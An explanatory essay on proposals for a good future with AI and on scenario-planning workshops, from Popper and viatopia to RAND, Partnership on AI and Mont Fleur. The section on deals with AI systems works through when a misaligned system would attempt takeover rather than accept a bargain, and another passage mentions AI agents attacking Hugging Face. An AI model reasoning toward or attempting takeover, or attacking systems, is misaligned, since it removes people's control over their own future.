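AI might improve planners' knowledge. Popper claims that we *cannot* have the knowledge that utopian planning needs, but J. McKenzie Alexander points out that Popper's argument is only that we have not had the experience. Alexander still thinks Popper was right, because of the Soviet failure. A good enough AI system could presumably predict demand for individual goods, but planners would still have to decide what kind of society to build. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill observes that earlier generations were also confident about what kind of society to build, and that many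 of their utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look dystopian. He expects our descendants to find our utopias abhorrent.

### Piecemeal repair and protopia

Popper wanted reformers to fight "the greatest and most urgent evils of society" instead of pursuing its greatest good. He thought they should change one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the arbitration courts, see what happens, and correct their mistakes while they are small. He also thought people agree more easily about misery than about happiness, because everyone knows misery from experience while new kinds of happiness are theoretical.

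Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, called a similar outlook "protopia". According to Eklof's *Protopia* (2024), Kelly introduced the word in a blog post on 19 May 2011, partly to answer critics who called him a utopian. He wrote that he had never met a utopia he would want to live in. A protopia is better today than yesterday, though perhaps only a little. Kelly writes in *Slouching towards Protopia* that it is hard to picture because it contains as many new problems as new benefits. Big Think gives the example of a world that improves by 1 percent a year. Nobody would notice the change in any one year, but the world would be twice as good after about 70 years.

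Kelly's protopia is partly a forecast, because he thinks the world is heading there. Popper recommended a method, which someone could adopt without sharing Kelly's optimism.

MacAskill treats the two outlooks as one and concedes that it has much in its favor. But he objects that the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and a person who solves problems one by one has no way to decide which should come first. Governments could accelerate AI to cure diseases and create abundance as fast as possible, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. A reformer with no larger picture might be unable to choose, or might pursue short-term gains at the expense of the long run.

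Popper did have a way to rank problems. He thought public policy should put human misery first, and he named poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease as its sources. But this ranking favours problems that people already suffer from. Cancer kills people today and superintelligence does not yet exist, so a reformer who followed Popper closely would probably speed up AI development.

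Popper's method also relies on learning from mistakes. A government can drop a new kind of unemployment insurance if it fails, but it might not be able to regain control of its army after putting a superintelligence in charge. Piecemeal repair still seems the better approach for most AI policy, such as rules for diagnostic tools in hospitals, where mistakes are limited and someone can correct them.

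J. McKenzie Alexander looks for a middle course. He pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, with better societies higher up. A piecemeal reformer who only steps uphill will usually stop at the top of a nearby hill, even if a much higher one lies across the valley. To reach the higher hill, reformers may have to change several connected policies together.

Suppose a government pays for pensions with a tax on wages, and AI begins to replace workers. Raising the tax makes up the lost revenue for a while, but it also makes workers more expensive, which speeds up their replacement. Cutting the tax leaves pensioners short of money. Taxing capital and redesigning pensions at the same time might work even if neither change would help much alone.

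Alexander's historical examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and Clement Attlee's postwar reforms in Britain. Both governments changed many institutions at once, with enthusiastic public support and without planning every detail. They show that Popper's two options are not the only ones. But reformers who cross a valley accept that things will get worse for a time for a benefit nobody has yet seen. Popper feared this kind of reasoning, and it is only safe if voters can reverse the reforms partway through.

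### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill proposes that humanity aim for viatopia, an intermediate state whose name means "by way of this place". People can often recognise a good intermediate state without knowing the final goal. He compares humanity to a teenager who has little idea what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

To say what a viatopia would contain, he borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls defined primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming for. His examples are:

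- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society steer. The society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. Its ways of making decisions should help people achieve what they value, and it should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the whole list provisional.

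The list is not entirely neutral, because a religious community that considers great wealth corrupting does not want material abundance. The list also leaves open MacAskill's question about pace, since faster progress would bring abundance sooner but slower progress would probably keep the risk of catastrophe lower.

The idea of a waystation suggests giving priority to preventing losses from which a society could never recover. A country that is poorer in 2040 than it might have been can catch up by 2060, but extinction and rule by people who cannot be removed are permanent. This favours slower progress whenever speed would add much to either danger. However, catching up later would not help people who die in the meantime of diseases that faster progress would have cured.

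Viatopia generalises the "long reflection", an earlier idea that MacAskill and Toby Ord promoted. In a long reflection, humanity first makes itself safe from calamity, then takes its time to debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one possible viatopia.

Somebody has to decide when the reflection has gone on long enough. If a majority can decide, it can end the reflection by declaring itself right, but if everyone has to agree, one person can prolong it forever. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests that the task might require "godlike oversight" or institutions that nobody knows how to build. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that the reflection could even begin, arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to take part and that the rest cannot agree on anything significant.

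Another reader proposed viatopia "all the way down", in which society never gives a final answer and only keeps getting better at improving itself. Nobody would then have to declare the reflection finished. But society would still face decisions it could not undo, such as whether to let anyone settle other solar systems, so it would have to ask each time whether it had reflected enough.

The same difficulty arises at the start, because making humanity safe probably requires large and irreversible decisions about world government, space and the deployment of AI, and the reflection is supposed to inform those decisions. *Mapping Positive Visions* treats this as the central paradox of the long reflection. It is a strong objection to a reflection that requires almost perfect safety before it begins, but a weaker one to a viatopia that tolerates some risk and begins with arrangements that people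 can undo.

A waystation could also become permanent. The stability that MacAskill wants would protect a bad waystation as well as a good one, and the officials who run it would have a motive to conclude that more reflection is needed. A rule against permanent rules must itself be permanent, or somebody may repeal it. Constitutions suggest a partial solution, since they are hard but not impossible to amend. However, AI may make amending them nearly impossible, because the systems that enforce a constitution would never retire or change sides.

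Waiting is also risky, and an invented example shows when the risk outweighs the benefits. Suppose humanity must choose between two permanent arrangements, one worth 100 and the other 20, and has an even chance of picking the better one today. Choosing now is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 on average. Reflection would raise the chance of choosing well to 90 percent and the average value to 92. But every decade of waiting brings a 10 percent chance that a dictator or a rogue AI system takes over and leaves nothing of value. If the reflection takes one decade, it is worth 92 × 0.9, or about 83. If it takes four decades, it is worth about 60, no better than choosing now. At a risk of only 2 percent per decade, the reflection could last about two centuries before it stopped being worthwhile.

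A reflection therefore has to be fairly safe before it can be long. The example also depends on people making progress by debating, which is not certain, and it leaves out everyone who dies in the meantime.

### Four families of proposals

Other writers have said more about how a good future would work. Their proposals fall into a few groups, and many plausible futures would combine several.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed "Paretotopia", in which abundance makes cooperation more attractive than conflict. Suppose that two rivals have 50 units of wealth each and that AI is about to multiply the total by 100. If they cooperate, each ends up with 5,000. If one attacks, either it takes all 10,000 or the war destroys the new technology and leaves it with its original 50. Suppose also that wealth matters less the more one has, so that each doubling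 is worth the same. Compared with cooperation, victory then gains one doubling, while ruin loses more than six. An attack makes sense only if the chance of ruin is below about 13 percent. Supporters also expect AI to make negotiation easier and to make wealth easier to defend than to seize.

The numbers change if the rivals have different values. A rival that values every unit of wealth equally would attack at any risk of ruin up to about 50 percent. A rival that mainly wants to be ahead may not care about abundance at all, since two countries cannot both be the stronger one. The proposal is also weakest in the years before abundance arrives, when each side may compete for advantage. Most positive visions have a similar gap. Bargaining guarantees only that both sides prefer any deal they reach to no deal, so someone who starts with nothing to trade may get very little.

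Liberal pluralists worry more about people who would impose their idea of the good on everyone else. In the future they propose, communities live by different values, and people can leave any community they dislike. Rulers whose subjects can leave have a reason to treat them well, so the world has to agree only on the rules of coexistence. This depends on people really being able to leave, which requires somewhere to go and protection from rulers or AI systems far more powerful than they are.

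Some authority must therefore be strong enough to force any community to let its members leave, and nobody can leave that authority. States already play this role, so the problem may not be fatal, but an authority that could restrain superintelligent systems would have to be much stronger than any existing state. The right to leave would also do little for children whose community raised them to fear the outside world, or for digital minds designed never to want to leave.

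Other proposals would have AI work out what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls his version "coherent extrapolated volition". He describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. A powerful AI system would predict how everyone's wishes would develop under those conditions and look for agreement. It would need strong agreement to act, but less to hold back. If people's wishes did not converge, it should fail visibly instead of forcing an answer. A "Last Judge" could veto the result. Yudkowsky intends this as a starting point, after which humanity would decide what to do next. In decentralised versions, each person's AI agent works out that person's considered preferences and bargains with other people's agents.

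Both versions assume that the extrapolation is accurate, which nobody knows how to check. If an AI system reported that humanity would, on reflection, give up elections, critics could not tell whether it was right, because the wiser people who supposedly agree with it do not exist. Somebody must also decide beforehand whether animals and digital minds count. The decentralised version gives no single system so much authority, but it has no way to correct mistakes that everyone makes. In a society that accepted slavery, a slaveholder's agent might bargain for him more skilfully without questioning slavery itself.

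The least hopeful proposals are bargains with AI systems that could otherwise take everything. Humanity would accept a limited share of the universe in return for survival and the freedom to flourish within that share. The AI systems would need a reason to agree. Humans might still decide whether to release them, for example, or the systems might want a reputation for keeping promises.

MacAskill suggests another reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Developers could try to make AI systems risk-averse, so that a system with the wrong goals would still choose a deal over an attempted takeover. Suppose a deal would guarantee the system a tenth of what it is pursuing, while a takeover attempt would have a one-in-five chance of getting all of it. A risk-neutral system would attempt the takeover because the expected gain is twice as large, but a sufficiently risk-averse system would take the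 deal.

Trust is the main obstacle to making deals with AI systems. If humans understood a system's thinking well enough to know that it would keep a deal, they could probably have built one that shared their values instead. They would also lose leverage as the system grew stronger, until it could dictate the terms. Deals therefore look more promising with early systems that humans can still restrain than as a permanent settlement with a superintelligence.

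### The two futures in AI Pathways

These proposals are so abstract that it is hard to imagine an ordinary day in any of them. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, tried to be more concrete in AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* dates the project to August 2025. Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts, including Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and revised the scenarios after several rounds of feedback. They wanted to widen the range of futures under discussion and did not recommend either scenario.

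In the "Tool AI" future, people build powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act on their own. The scenario's key assumption is that such tools can deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. It also includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. A commenter on the project's announcement welcomed these funds because people who lost their wages could still have income and influence as owners.

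According to a passage the commenter quotes, nearly every expert interviewed for the scenario preferred a future of this kind, at least for the near term. But in the commenter's survey of an effective altruism forum, only one of 39 respondents voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project replied that people saw Tool AI as mostly an interim arrangement that leaves society free to develop AGI later, once it is better prepared. This explains the discrepancy well, though neither group was a representative sample.

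It is harder to say how anyone would keep AI systems to the role of tools. A company whose systems act on their own can offer to do a customer's work instead of helping with it, and a government may want the same advantage over its rivals. Developers have already built such agents, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so limiting AI systems to tools now requires developers to give those agents up.

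The other scenario describes "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), in which people speed up technologies that protect them without concentrating power. For instance, neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries that earn money by selling services to the electricity grid and supply power during outages. The scenario depends on defence keeping pace with attack, even though widespread access to powerful technology would also help attackers. Poorer places might also be unable to afford the protection.

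The commenter objected that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' power and that growing food under artificial light is inefficient. These may be serious problems, but the scenario has the advantage of being specific enough for somebody to find them. Nobody can look up the cost of a Paretotopia the way they can look up the price of a battery.

### Destinations and processes

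A permanent bargain with AI systems is a destination, meaning that its supporters can describe the final arrangement and succeed only if the world reaches it. Supporters of a destination will close off other options to secure it. Liberal pluralism is a process, or what *Mapping Positive Visions* calls a generator. Its supporters specify how communities should treat one another and accept whatever follows, even if the result would look strange to people today. They regard closing off options as a failure.

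The two can overlap. Yudkowsky's proposal is a process for finding out where to go, while "Stratified utopia" describes a destination that leaves room for disagreement. It reserves Earth and its surroundings for people who value familiar things such as family and sacred places, and gives distant galaxies to people who want to do good on the largest possible scale. Because the two groups care about different resources, each could in theory get about 99 percent of what it wants.

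A process is the safer choice for people who do not yet know what to aim for, but it still favours some outcomes over others. Exit rights are worth more to people who can afford to move, and bargaining favours those who start with more. Competition between communities might leave only the fastest-growing ones, even if nobody coerced anyone. People choosing a process should therefore imagine several futures it could produce and ask whether they could accept the worst.

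Many disagreements about visions come from disagreements about facts or the nature of morality. Someone who expects attack to be much easier than defence will doubt that many independent powers can coexist, and may reluctantly prefer a single world authority. Someone who believes in moral truths that a good enough reasoner could discover will have more confidence in extrapolation. Arguing about these beliefs directly is probably more productive than arguing about the visions. The participants are a narrow group. *Mapping Positive Visions* concedes that its proposals come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist community and analytic philosophy, and it lists religious and non-Western thought as work still to do.

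### What makes a provisional vision useful

Popper argued against people who fix a blueprint and then need the power to carry it out. His argument is much weaker against a vision that people expect to revise. Such a vision can work like a scientific hypothesis, which Popper thought people should propose, test and replace, but it is easy to call a vision provisional and then never change it.

A vision should therefore state its assumptions in a form that could prove false. "Defence will keep pace with attack" is too vague to check, but people could check an assumption such as "By 2032, most countries can produce a vaccine against a new virus within 60 days." The Foresight Institute did something similar with Metaculus, publishing forecasting questions about milestones in each of its two futures. A missed milestone would give supporters a reason to reconsider the vision, though it would not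 refute the whole of it.

The early steps should also be reversible in practice. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if AI began to displace it too quickly. Restoring it would require them to retain expertise and institutional knowledge. For example, a tax office that lets AI assess every return can go back to human assessment only while it still employs people who know how to do it. Moon and Boudreaux warn that no single change like this looks catastrophic, so organisations need to track human participation in important decisions over time.

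Setting a date for revision gives critics a fixed occasion to challenge the vision. If a government adopted the Tool AI future in 2027 and scheduled a review for 2029, its supporters would have to show by then that limited systems were producing the medical advances they had promised. The interval should be short while AI is changing quickly, because a scenario can look dated in little more than a year, as "Plateau" did. The review should cover the vision itself, and safety measures should stay in force until the review is complete.

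A provisional vision can also be very modest. In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to realise the benefits of AI. Humans must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI systems, and the world's competing powers must have a security arrangement stable enough to let them build such a way of life. People who disagree about how fast AI should advance, or about what it is ultimately for, could accept both. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on both RAND studies, explains why in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), where he calls agency "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value". That would make agency a societal primary good in MacAskill's sense.

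The aim may also appeal to rivals. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights its claim that Washington and Beijing, despite their differences, both want to avoid a future in which they can no longer determine their own course. This comes close to describing a tolerable settlement. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which gives up on winning the race to AGI and tries to deter conflict and make the AI ecosystem more resilient. This strategy is also modest, but Beijing is less likely to adopt it as a common aim because it is American and includes new capabilities to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

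The RAND aim is easy to agree on partly because it is vague. A dictatorship that keeps AI under its control has preserved the state's self-determination, even if its citizens have no agency. "Meaningful" agency could mean anything from real control to signing off on decisions that AI systems have already made. A government that adopted the aim could make it more definite without describing a whole future. For example, it might require that human staff be able to take over running the electricity grid and the courts from AI systems within a week. It could test this every year and reconsider the requirement after three years.

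## How is such an exercise run, and what has it produced?

The best-documented exercise of this kind on AI is the workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) includes the scenarios, reading and agenda, so another group could repeat the workshop.

### Seven hours in Washington

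Twelve people took part, including business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive-branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection to RAND or the Long Run Institute, such as a seat on an advisory board. The organisers sent them about 35 pages to read beforehand, 30 of them on history.

The organisers first had to decide which future to start from. Road to Zero, an earlier RAND study, began with an agreed goal because its participants already wanted to eliminate traffic deaths in the United States. The AI group had no such goal. Its members had given little thought to what a good future with AI would look like, and one day was too short to invent one, so the organisers supplied two scenarios set in 2045.

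"Rising Choir" came from a competition for people early in their AI careers, run by Existential Hope, a project of the Foresight Institute. In this future, an open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. collects the opinions of billions of people and proposes compromises on anything from a drinking fountain to an international treaty. Humanoid robots outnumber people two to one and do more than 95 percent of daily tasks. AGI does not exist, partly because regulation has held it back. The world economy has grown twentyfold, which would take growth of about 16 percent a year for two decades.

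RAND staff wrote "The Singularis" as a less decentralised alternative. People with AI enhancements in their bodies live alongside people without them, AI systems allocate resources, and everyone receives a basic income and works ten hours a week on community projects. The story follows two friends, the enhanced Aidhan and the unenhanced Nedd, through an ordinary day. The scenario includes a warning that society could split between enhanced and unenhanced people. Much of the rest, such as the aim of "fostering unity across all sentient diversity", is too vague to plan for.

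In the morning the participants split into two groups, one for each scenario. The organisers asked them to imagine that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI had made human flourishing possible, to the surprise of people who remembered 2025. They had to explain what happened between 2025 and 2030, what followed, and which surprises helped or got in the way. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed a spokesperson from each group as the book's author. The device is clever because an author looking back from 2045 has to explain how her world came about and cannot object that it is impossible.

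The exercise worked better for one group than for the other. The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. Participants doubted that V.O.I.C.E. would give enough weight to experts and pointed out that technological advances do not always raise productivity. They also noted that China's population might fall to 700 million by 2060, so robots would have to make up for the missing workers.

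The Singularis group did find a path. Patients with chronic illnesses would demand AI enhancements as treatment, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually go beyond restoring normal health. Regulators could face a decision on this path quite early. If someone develops an implant that restores failing memory, regulators must decide whether healthy people may have it too.

Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases, on technologies that displaced workers, investment booms and crashes, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The case on workers is the hardest to reconcile with the two scenarios. According to it, real wages took around 70 years to catch up with productivity after the Industrial Revolution began, and the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Some recent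 research finds that wages recovered sooner. But if AI caused a 70-year delay starting in 2025, wages would not catch up until 2095, half a century after everyone is living comfortably in both scenarios.

The groups then revised their paths. The Rising Choir group stopped attacking its scenario and asked which twentieth-century institutions would need rebuilding. Participants discussed Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage complicated problems without state direction, and imagined a political or economic shock that turned people towards decentralised government. The Singularis group discussed regulation and investment. Its members worried that governments lack AI expertise, that universities cannot afford to reproduce the results of commercial laboratories, and that large companies had proposed licences to keep competitors out.

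The record of this discussion also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that useful AI may need less capital than people thought. That argument became famous with the model DeepSeek released in January 2025, seven months after the workshop, so the remark was probably added later. The proceedings are better read as the organisers' account of the day than as a transcript.

Lempert and colleagues think the history helped to broaden the afternoon discussion. They may be right, but the groups were also making their second attempt, after an hour of raising objections and a session hearing each other's ideas. Both groups received the history, so there was no comparison group.

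### What the workshop recommended

Participants wanted more flexible regulation and a government with enough expertise to administer it. They thought competition law might need rethinking because AI monopolies could form quickly. Some suggested that AI services might eventually count as utilities, required to be affordable, reliable and open to all customers. Participants were also concerned that public spending on research had fallen behind private spending, and favoured international cooperation to keep regulation from fragmenting.

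These ideas are sensible but general. The same people might well have produced them without imagining 2045, and hardly any of the ideas depend on which scenario one prefers. This is partly by design, because the organisers expected people to disagree about the ideal future and hoped to find near-term policies that fit many different ones. But the workshop's themes include neither deadlines nor the agencies responsible for acting.

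The organisers list four improvements for next time. They would let participants write their own scenarios, even if this took two days. The scenarios would be more detailed and based on data, covering topics such as labour markets and the distribution of wealth. They would invite a wider range of people, including ordinary citizens and members of marginalised communities. They would also test whether the history makes a difference, for example by surveying participants before and after the workshop and running some workshops without the history.

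### Getting people to imagine a good future

SCRIPTS, a research cluster that studies liberal societies, invited 17 people to an afternoon workshop in Berlin on 8 May 2026 to write their own scenarios of how AI might change such societies by 2036. According to SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026), one group wrote a dystopia, one a utopia and one something in between, each with help from a science-fiction expert.

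The utopia was perhaps the hardest to write. The dystopian group could exaggerate things that already exist, and it got laughs with an Olympic opening ceremony in Berlin that turned out to be a broadcast, because the city had again failed to win the Games. Before describing a good life, the utopian group felt that it had to break up monopolies, share out technology companies' profits and introduce a basic income.

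Isabella Hermann, who guided the utopian group, had doubts about the task. Her earlier workshops had produced visions of flying cars, or of societies in which well-informed people automatically make the right decisions. Hermann (2026) recounts in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* that this group avoided both by following a teenager called Kai through a typical day, in which AI stays mostly in the background and helps with learning and civic life. One participant told her he had never thought so positively about the future.

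A policymaker would probably learn more from the repairs the group made first than from Kai's day. Those repairs are disputable claims about what a good future requires. They also reflect the politics of about five people, and a different group might have started by cutting taxes or deregulating energy.

The organisers of an earlier online workshop for about 90 people found that good futures can also be dull. The World Economic Forum and a Berkeley research centre on AI had asked for explicitly positive scenarios to use in a film competition. Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop*, written by one of the designers, explains how they introduced conflict. Each group told the story of its future in four newspaper headlines: an obstacle, a promising development, a setback and a final success. Each group also chose what its society should measure and improve, and another group then explained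 how pursuing those measures could go wrong. Halfway through a later exercise, the organisers announced that an earthquake had struck and asked how each society's institutions would cope.

These devices were meant to keep people interested, but they also test a vision. The earthquake would have been a good test for the Rising Choir group, because even if V.O.I.C.E. normally consults everyone, somebody still has to decide where to send the ambulances when the network is down.

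Contests reach people whom workshop organisers would never think to invite. The Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022 to counter the mostly dystopian futures in the media. Worldbuilding means describing an imagined society in enough detail that its parts fit together, and the institute hoped the entries would inspire real projects. It has since supported a course in which students combine worldbuilding with backcasting to design scenarios for 2035. However, contest entrants don't have to negotiate with anyone who would lose out in the world they describe. The best-documented use of a contest entry is probably that of Rising Choir, which was entered in Existential Hope's competition. Two former members of Congress later took part in a session to work on it, though they weren't considering a bill.

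### When visions become policies

People who share a vision may still want incompatible policies. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on which parts of an AI system, such as its code, training data or trained model, developers should make public. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them from universities. Groups of seven to nine imagined the world they wanted in ten years, proposed actions to bring it about, and listed questions for research.

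The participants' visions had much in common, including shared prosperity, democratic control of AI, a say over their own data, and technology that does not damage the environment. The actions they proposed were harder to reconcile. One group wrote that openness is "compulsory" and also that systems should be "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Some participants wanted legal protection for developers who release open models, while others wanted those developers to be liable for foreseeable harm.

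Smith and colleagues chose not to seek consensus, because pressure to agree can silence minorities. They found most of the contradictions by comparing written proposals, since participants seldom disagreed openly. This finding is useful because a facilitator who ended the workshop after the first session could have honestly reported broad agreement. However, most participants were based in the United States, and the researcher who led the analysis had also helped run the event, so other people might have sorted the proposals differently.

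Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society, started with policies. Its *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that it and the Windfall Trust gathered 46 people in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. About a third came from industry, including frontier AI laboratories, and most of the others came from trade unions and civil society.

The exercise used two scenarios for 2030. In "Slow", AI disrupts work gradually, and people get fewer hours than they want or earn unpredictable amounts. In "Fast", jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Neither future is desirable, so the exercise tested policies against exploratory scenarios rather than backcasting from a desirable one. Participants looked for actions worth taking in 2026 whichever future arrived. They started from a list of proposals, revised it in small groups and voted on the most promising.

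In the discussions about the United States, participants favoured taxing the wealth that AI generates, extending collective bargaining, expanding unemployment insurance and training, and making access to public services depend less on having a job. In the discussions about the rest of the world, they favoured open models trained on local data, worker protections in public purchasing, a voice for workers in how employers use AI, and better data on how AI affects jobs.

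They disagreed about much else. Participants in the American discussions generally wanted more training in both scenarios, but those in the global discussions tended to think it mattered mainly if change was slow. Some groups wanted unemployment insurance to expand automatically once conditions reached a set threshold, while others replied that governments have historically built such measures only after a crisis. Proposals for governments to own shares in leading AI companies met resistance in the American discussions, and proposals to pause AI agents already in use met resistance in the global ones.

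Many participants also worried that their proposals were too small for the Fast scenario. This is a general problem with looking for policies that work in every future, because a measure mild enough to make sense if little changes may be far too weak if most people lose their jobs. An exercise that looks for such policies should therefore also list measures that a government would need only in the extreme case but would have to prepare in advance.

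### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a ministry wants to know which AI policies to adopt in 2027, and its advisers disagree about what 2045 should look like. They work backward from three visions of that year.

- **Tools.** AI gives advice and designs things, but a person approves every important action. By 2040, hospitals, banks and armies must have stopped buying systems that act alone. To enforce this, inspectors need a reliable way to recognise such systems by 2035, so the government must start hiring people who can develop one before 2030.
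- **Many owners.** Towns, firms and cooperatives run their own powerful models, and nobody can switch them all off. By 2040, defences must be good enough to withstand the misuse that wide access allows. By 2035, a town must be able to afford the computing power. Before 2030, it must still be legal to publish powerful models, and somebody independent of the developers must be able to tell which ones are dangerous.
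- **Shared dividend.** A few closely supervised companies run AI systems that do most of the work, and citizens live on a share of the profits. By 2040, that share must be large enough to replace wages. The government must secure it by about 2035, while companies still need workers and strikes still hurt. Before 2030, officials must be able to find out what the systems can do and what they earn, and people who lose their jobs early will need an income.

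The advisers then judge four policies against each vision.

| Policy for 2027 | Tools | Many owners | Shared dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire public experts to test powerful models | Helps: inspectors can recognise systems that act alone | Helps: towns learn which models are dangerous | Helps: supervisors understand what the companies have built |
| Raise unemployment benefits automatically when jobs disappear | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps: people have an income until the dividend is large enough |
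| Ban publication of the most powerful models | Helps: users cannot remove the approval step | Blocks it | Helps: there are fewer developers to supervise |
| Require a person to approve each important AI decision in public services | Helps | Hurts a little: towns cannot set their own rules | Hurts: AI can replace less work |

Public testing and automatic benefits are the robust policies here because they help under all three visions. Testing is more urgent because every backcast requires it before 2030.

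The details of a policy can change its place in the grid. Supporters of Many owners will welcome testers who publish their findings. If the testers can also block a model's publication, the same supporters may see them as a threat, much as the Singularis group feared that licences would protect large companies. The results also depend on which visions the grid includes. An adviser who wants the state to stay out of AI altogether would reject the testing programme, but the grid would not show her objection because it has no column for her vision.

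The grid shows who would lose from a ban on publication, though it does not settle whether to ban it. It also helps the advisers look for a compromise. A two-year ban keeps more options open than immediate publication, because a government can lift a ban but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Supporters of Many owners might accept this if they trusted the government to let the ban expire and did not expect the largest companies to become too powerful to challenge in the meantime.

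The ministry could then check the robust policies against the Slow and Fast scenarios. The government could probably afford automatic benefits in Slow. In Fast, the money for them might run out within a year unless the government had also found a way to tax AI profits.

### Mont Fleur

People who distrust each other can also work on scenarios together, and the best-known case comes from South Africa. Between Nelson Mandela's release in February 1990 and the first elections open to all races in April 1994, the country was negotiating a new political system amid widespread violence. The economist Pieter le Roux gathered 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people at the Mont Fleur conference centre outside Cape Town for three workshops of three days each, held between September 1991 and March 1992.

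The participants came as individuals, so they did not have to defend a party line. As Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) recounts, they began with 30 stories about the next ten years, cut them to nine, and finally agreed on four:

- In "Ostrich", the white minority government avoids a negotiated settlement.
- In "Lame Duck", a settlement produces a government too weak to act.
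- In "Icarus", a popular new government spends more than the country can afford.
- In "Flight of the Flamingos", sustainable policies bring democracy and growth that everyone shares.

Participants could reject a story for being implausible but not for being unwelcome. They dropped one, in which the Chinese army helped liberate South Africa, because nobody could make it convincing. The scenarios were exploratory, although the team clearly hoped for the Flamingos scenario. The team found its desirable future largely by elimination, after agreeing that armed revolution, continued minority rule and several other popular ideas would fail. Rivals may be able to reach this kind of agreement even when they want different things.

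The group was less mixed than its reputation suggests. The published scenarios describe the group as left of centre, although it included business people. Adam Kahane, who facilitated the workshops, regrets that the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in South African politics, did not take part.

The team took its scenarios to more than fifty groups, and a national newspaper published them as a supplement. President F. W. de Klerk reportedly responded, "I am not an Ostrich." The Icarus scenario attracted the most attention, because left-wing economists were warning their own side against overspending. Two of them, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, presented the scenarios to African National Congress (ANC) leaders, including Mandela, according to Reos Partners, a consultancy Kahane later co-founded.

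Manuel later became finance minister, and Mboweni became governor of the central bank. The new government was more careful with money than many people had expected. A column on the South African site Thought Leader quotes Manuel as telling Kahane that there was no "straight line" from Mont Fleur to the government's later economic programme, but that a fair amount of it went back to the workshops. He said he could still recite the scenarios with his eyes closed. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from someone who made the decisions, though he was speaking years later to the man who had run the exercise.

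Other influences pushed in the same direction. When the Mont Fleur team presented its work to cabinet ministers, one of them, Derek Keys, offered to show the team his own slides on the economy, which shocked them. Manuel discussed the slides with Mandela, who soon warned in a newspaper interview that the economy might be beyond repair by the time a democratic government took over. Thought Leader attributes Mandela's change of position to that conversation. Mandela seems to have changed his position because of the slides rather than the Mont Fleur presentation, but without the presentation Keys might never have shown them to Manuel's colleagues.

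South Africa had larger scenario projects than Mont Fleur. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004) describes one by the mining company Anglo American, whose team spoke to between 25,000 and 30,000 people in the 1980s and briefed senior ANC politicians in 1986. Another, by two financial companies, reached more than 45,000 people, including the president and members of the ANC's executive committee. Galer wanted to know whether such projects had contributed to political change, but he had not yet carried out his planned interviews when he wrote the paper.

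Mont Fleur gave South Africans some shared vocabulary, introduced influential people to one another, and probably made the ANC somewhat more cautious about spending. It does not deserve credit for the political settlement, and Kahane does not claim that it does, since dozens of other forums were meeting at the same time, alongside the formal negotiations. Its influence also does not prove that its advice was good. Even the admiring Thought Leader column concedes that South Africa had yet to show that its economic policy helped the poor as well as the rich.

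### Has any exercise changed a decision?

Nobody has shown that any of these AI exercises changed a policy decision. The RAND organisers did not formally evaluate their work. Partnership on AI is still developing the July proposals and plans to publish further reports. It says the US Department of Labor used the partnership's earlier guidelines on shared prosperity as a "north star" in 2024, but those guidelines came from a different project.

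Organisers report changes in how participants think. Lee designed a workshop at Georgetown in which people mapped AI's effects over 25 years and decided when each policy had to begin. He says it helped them work out what they needed to do now. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes an event where people considered a future in which AI could replace every job by 2030. They arrived with ideas for benefits and retraining and left asking what human participation in the economy is for. Neither organiser reports measuring whether these changes lasted.

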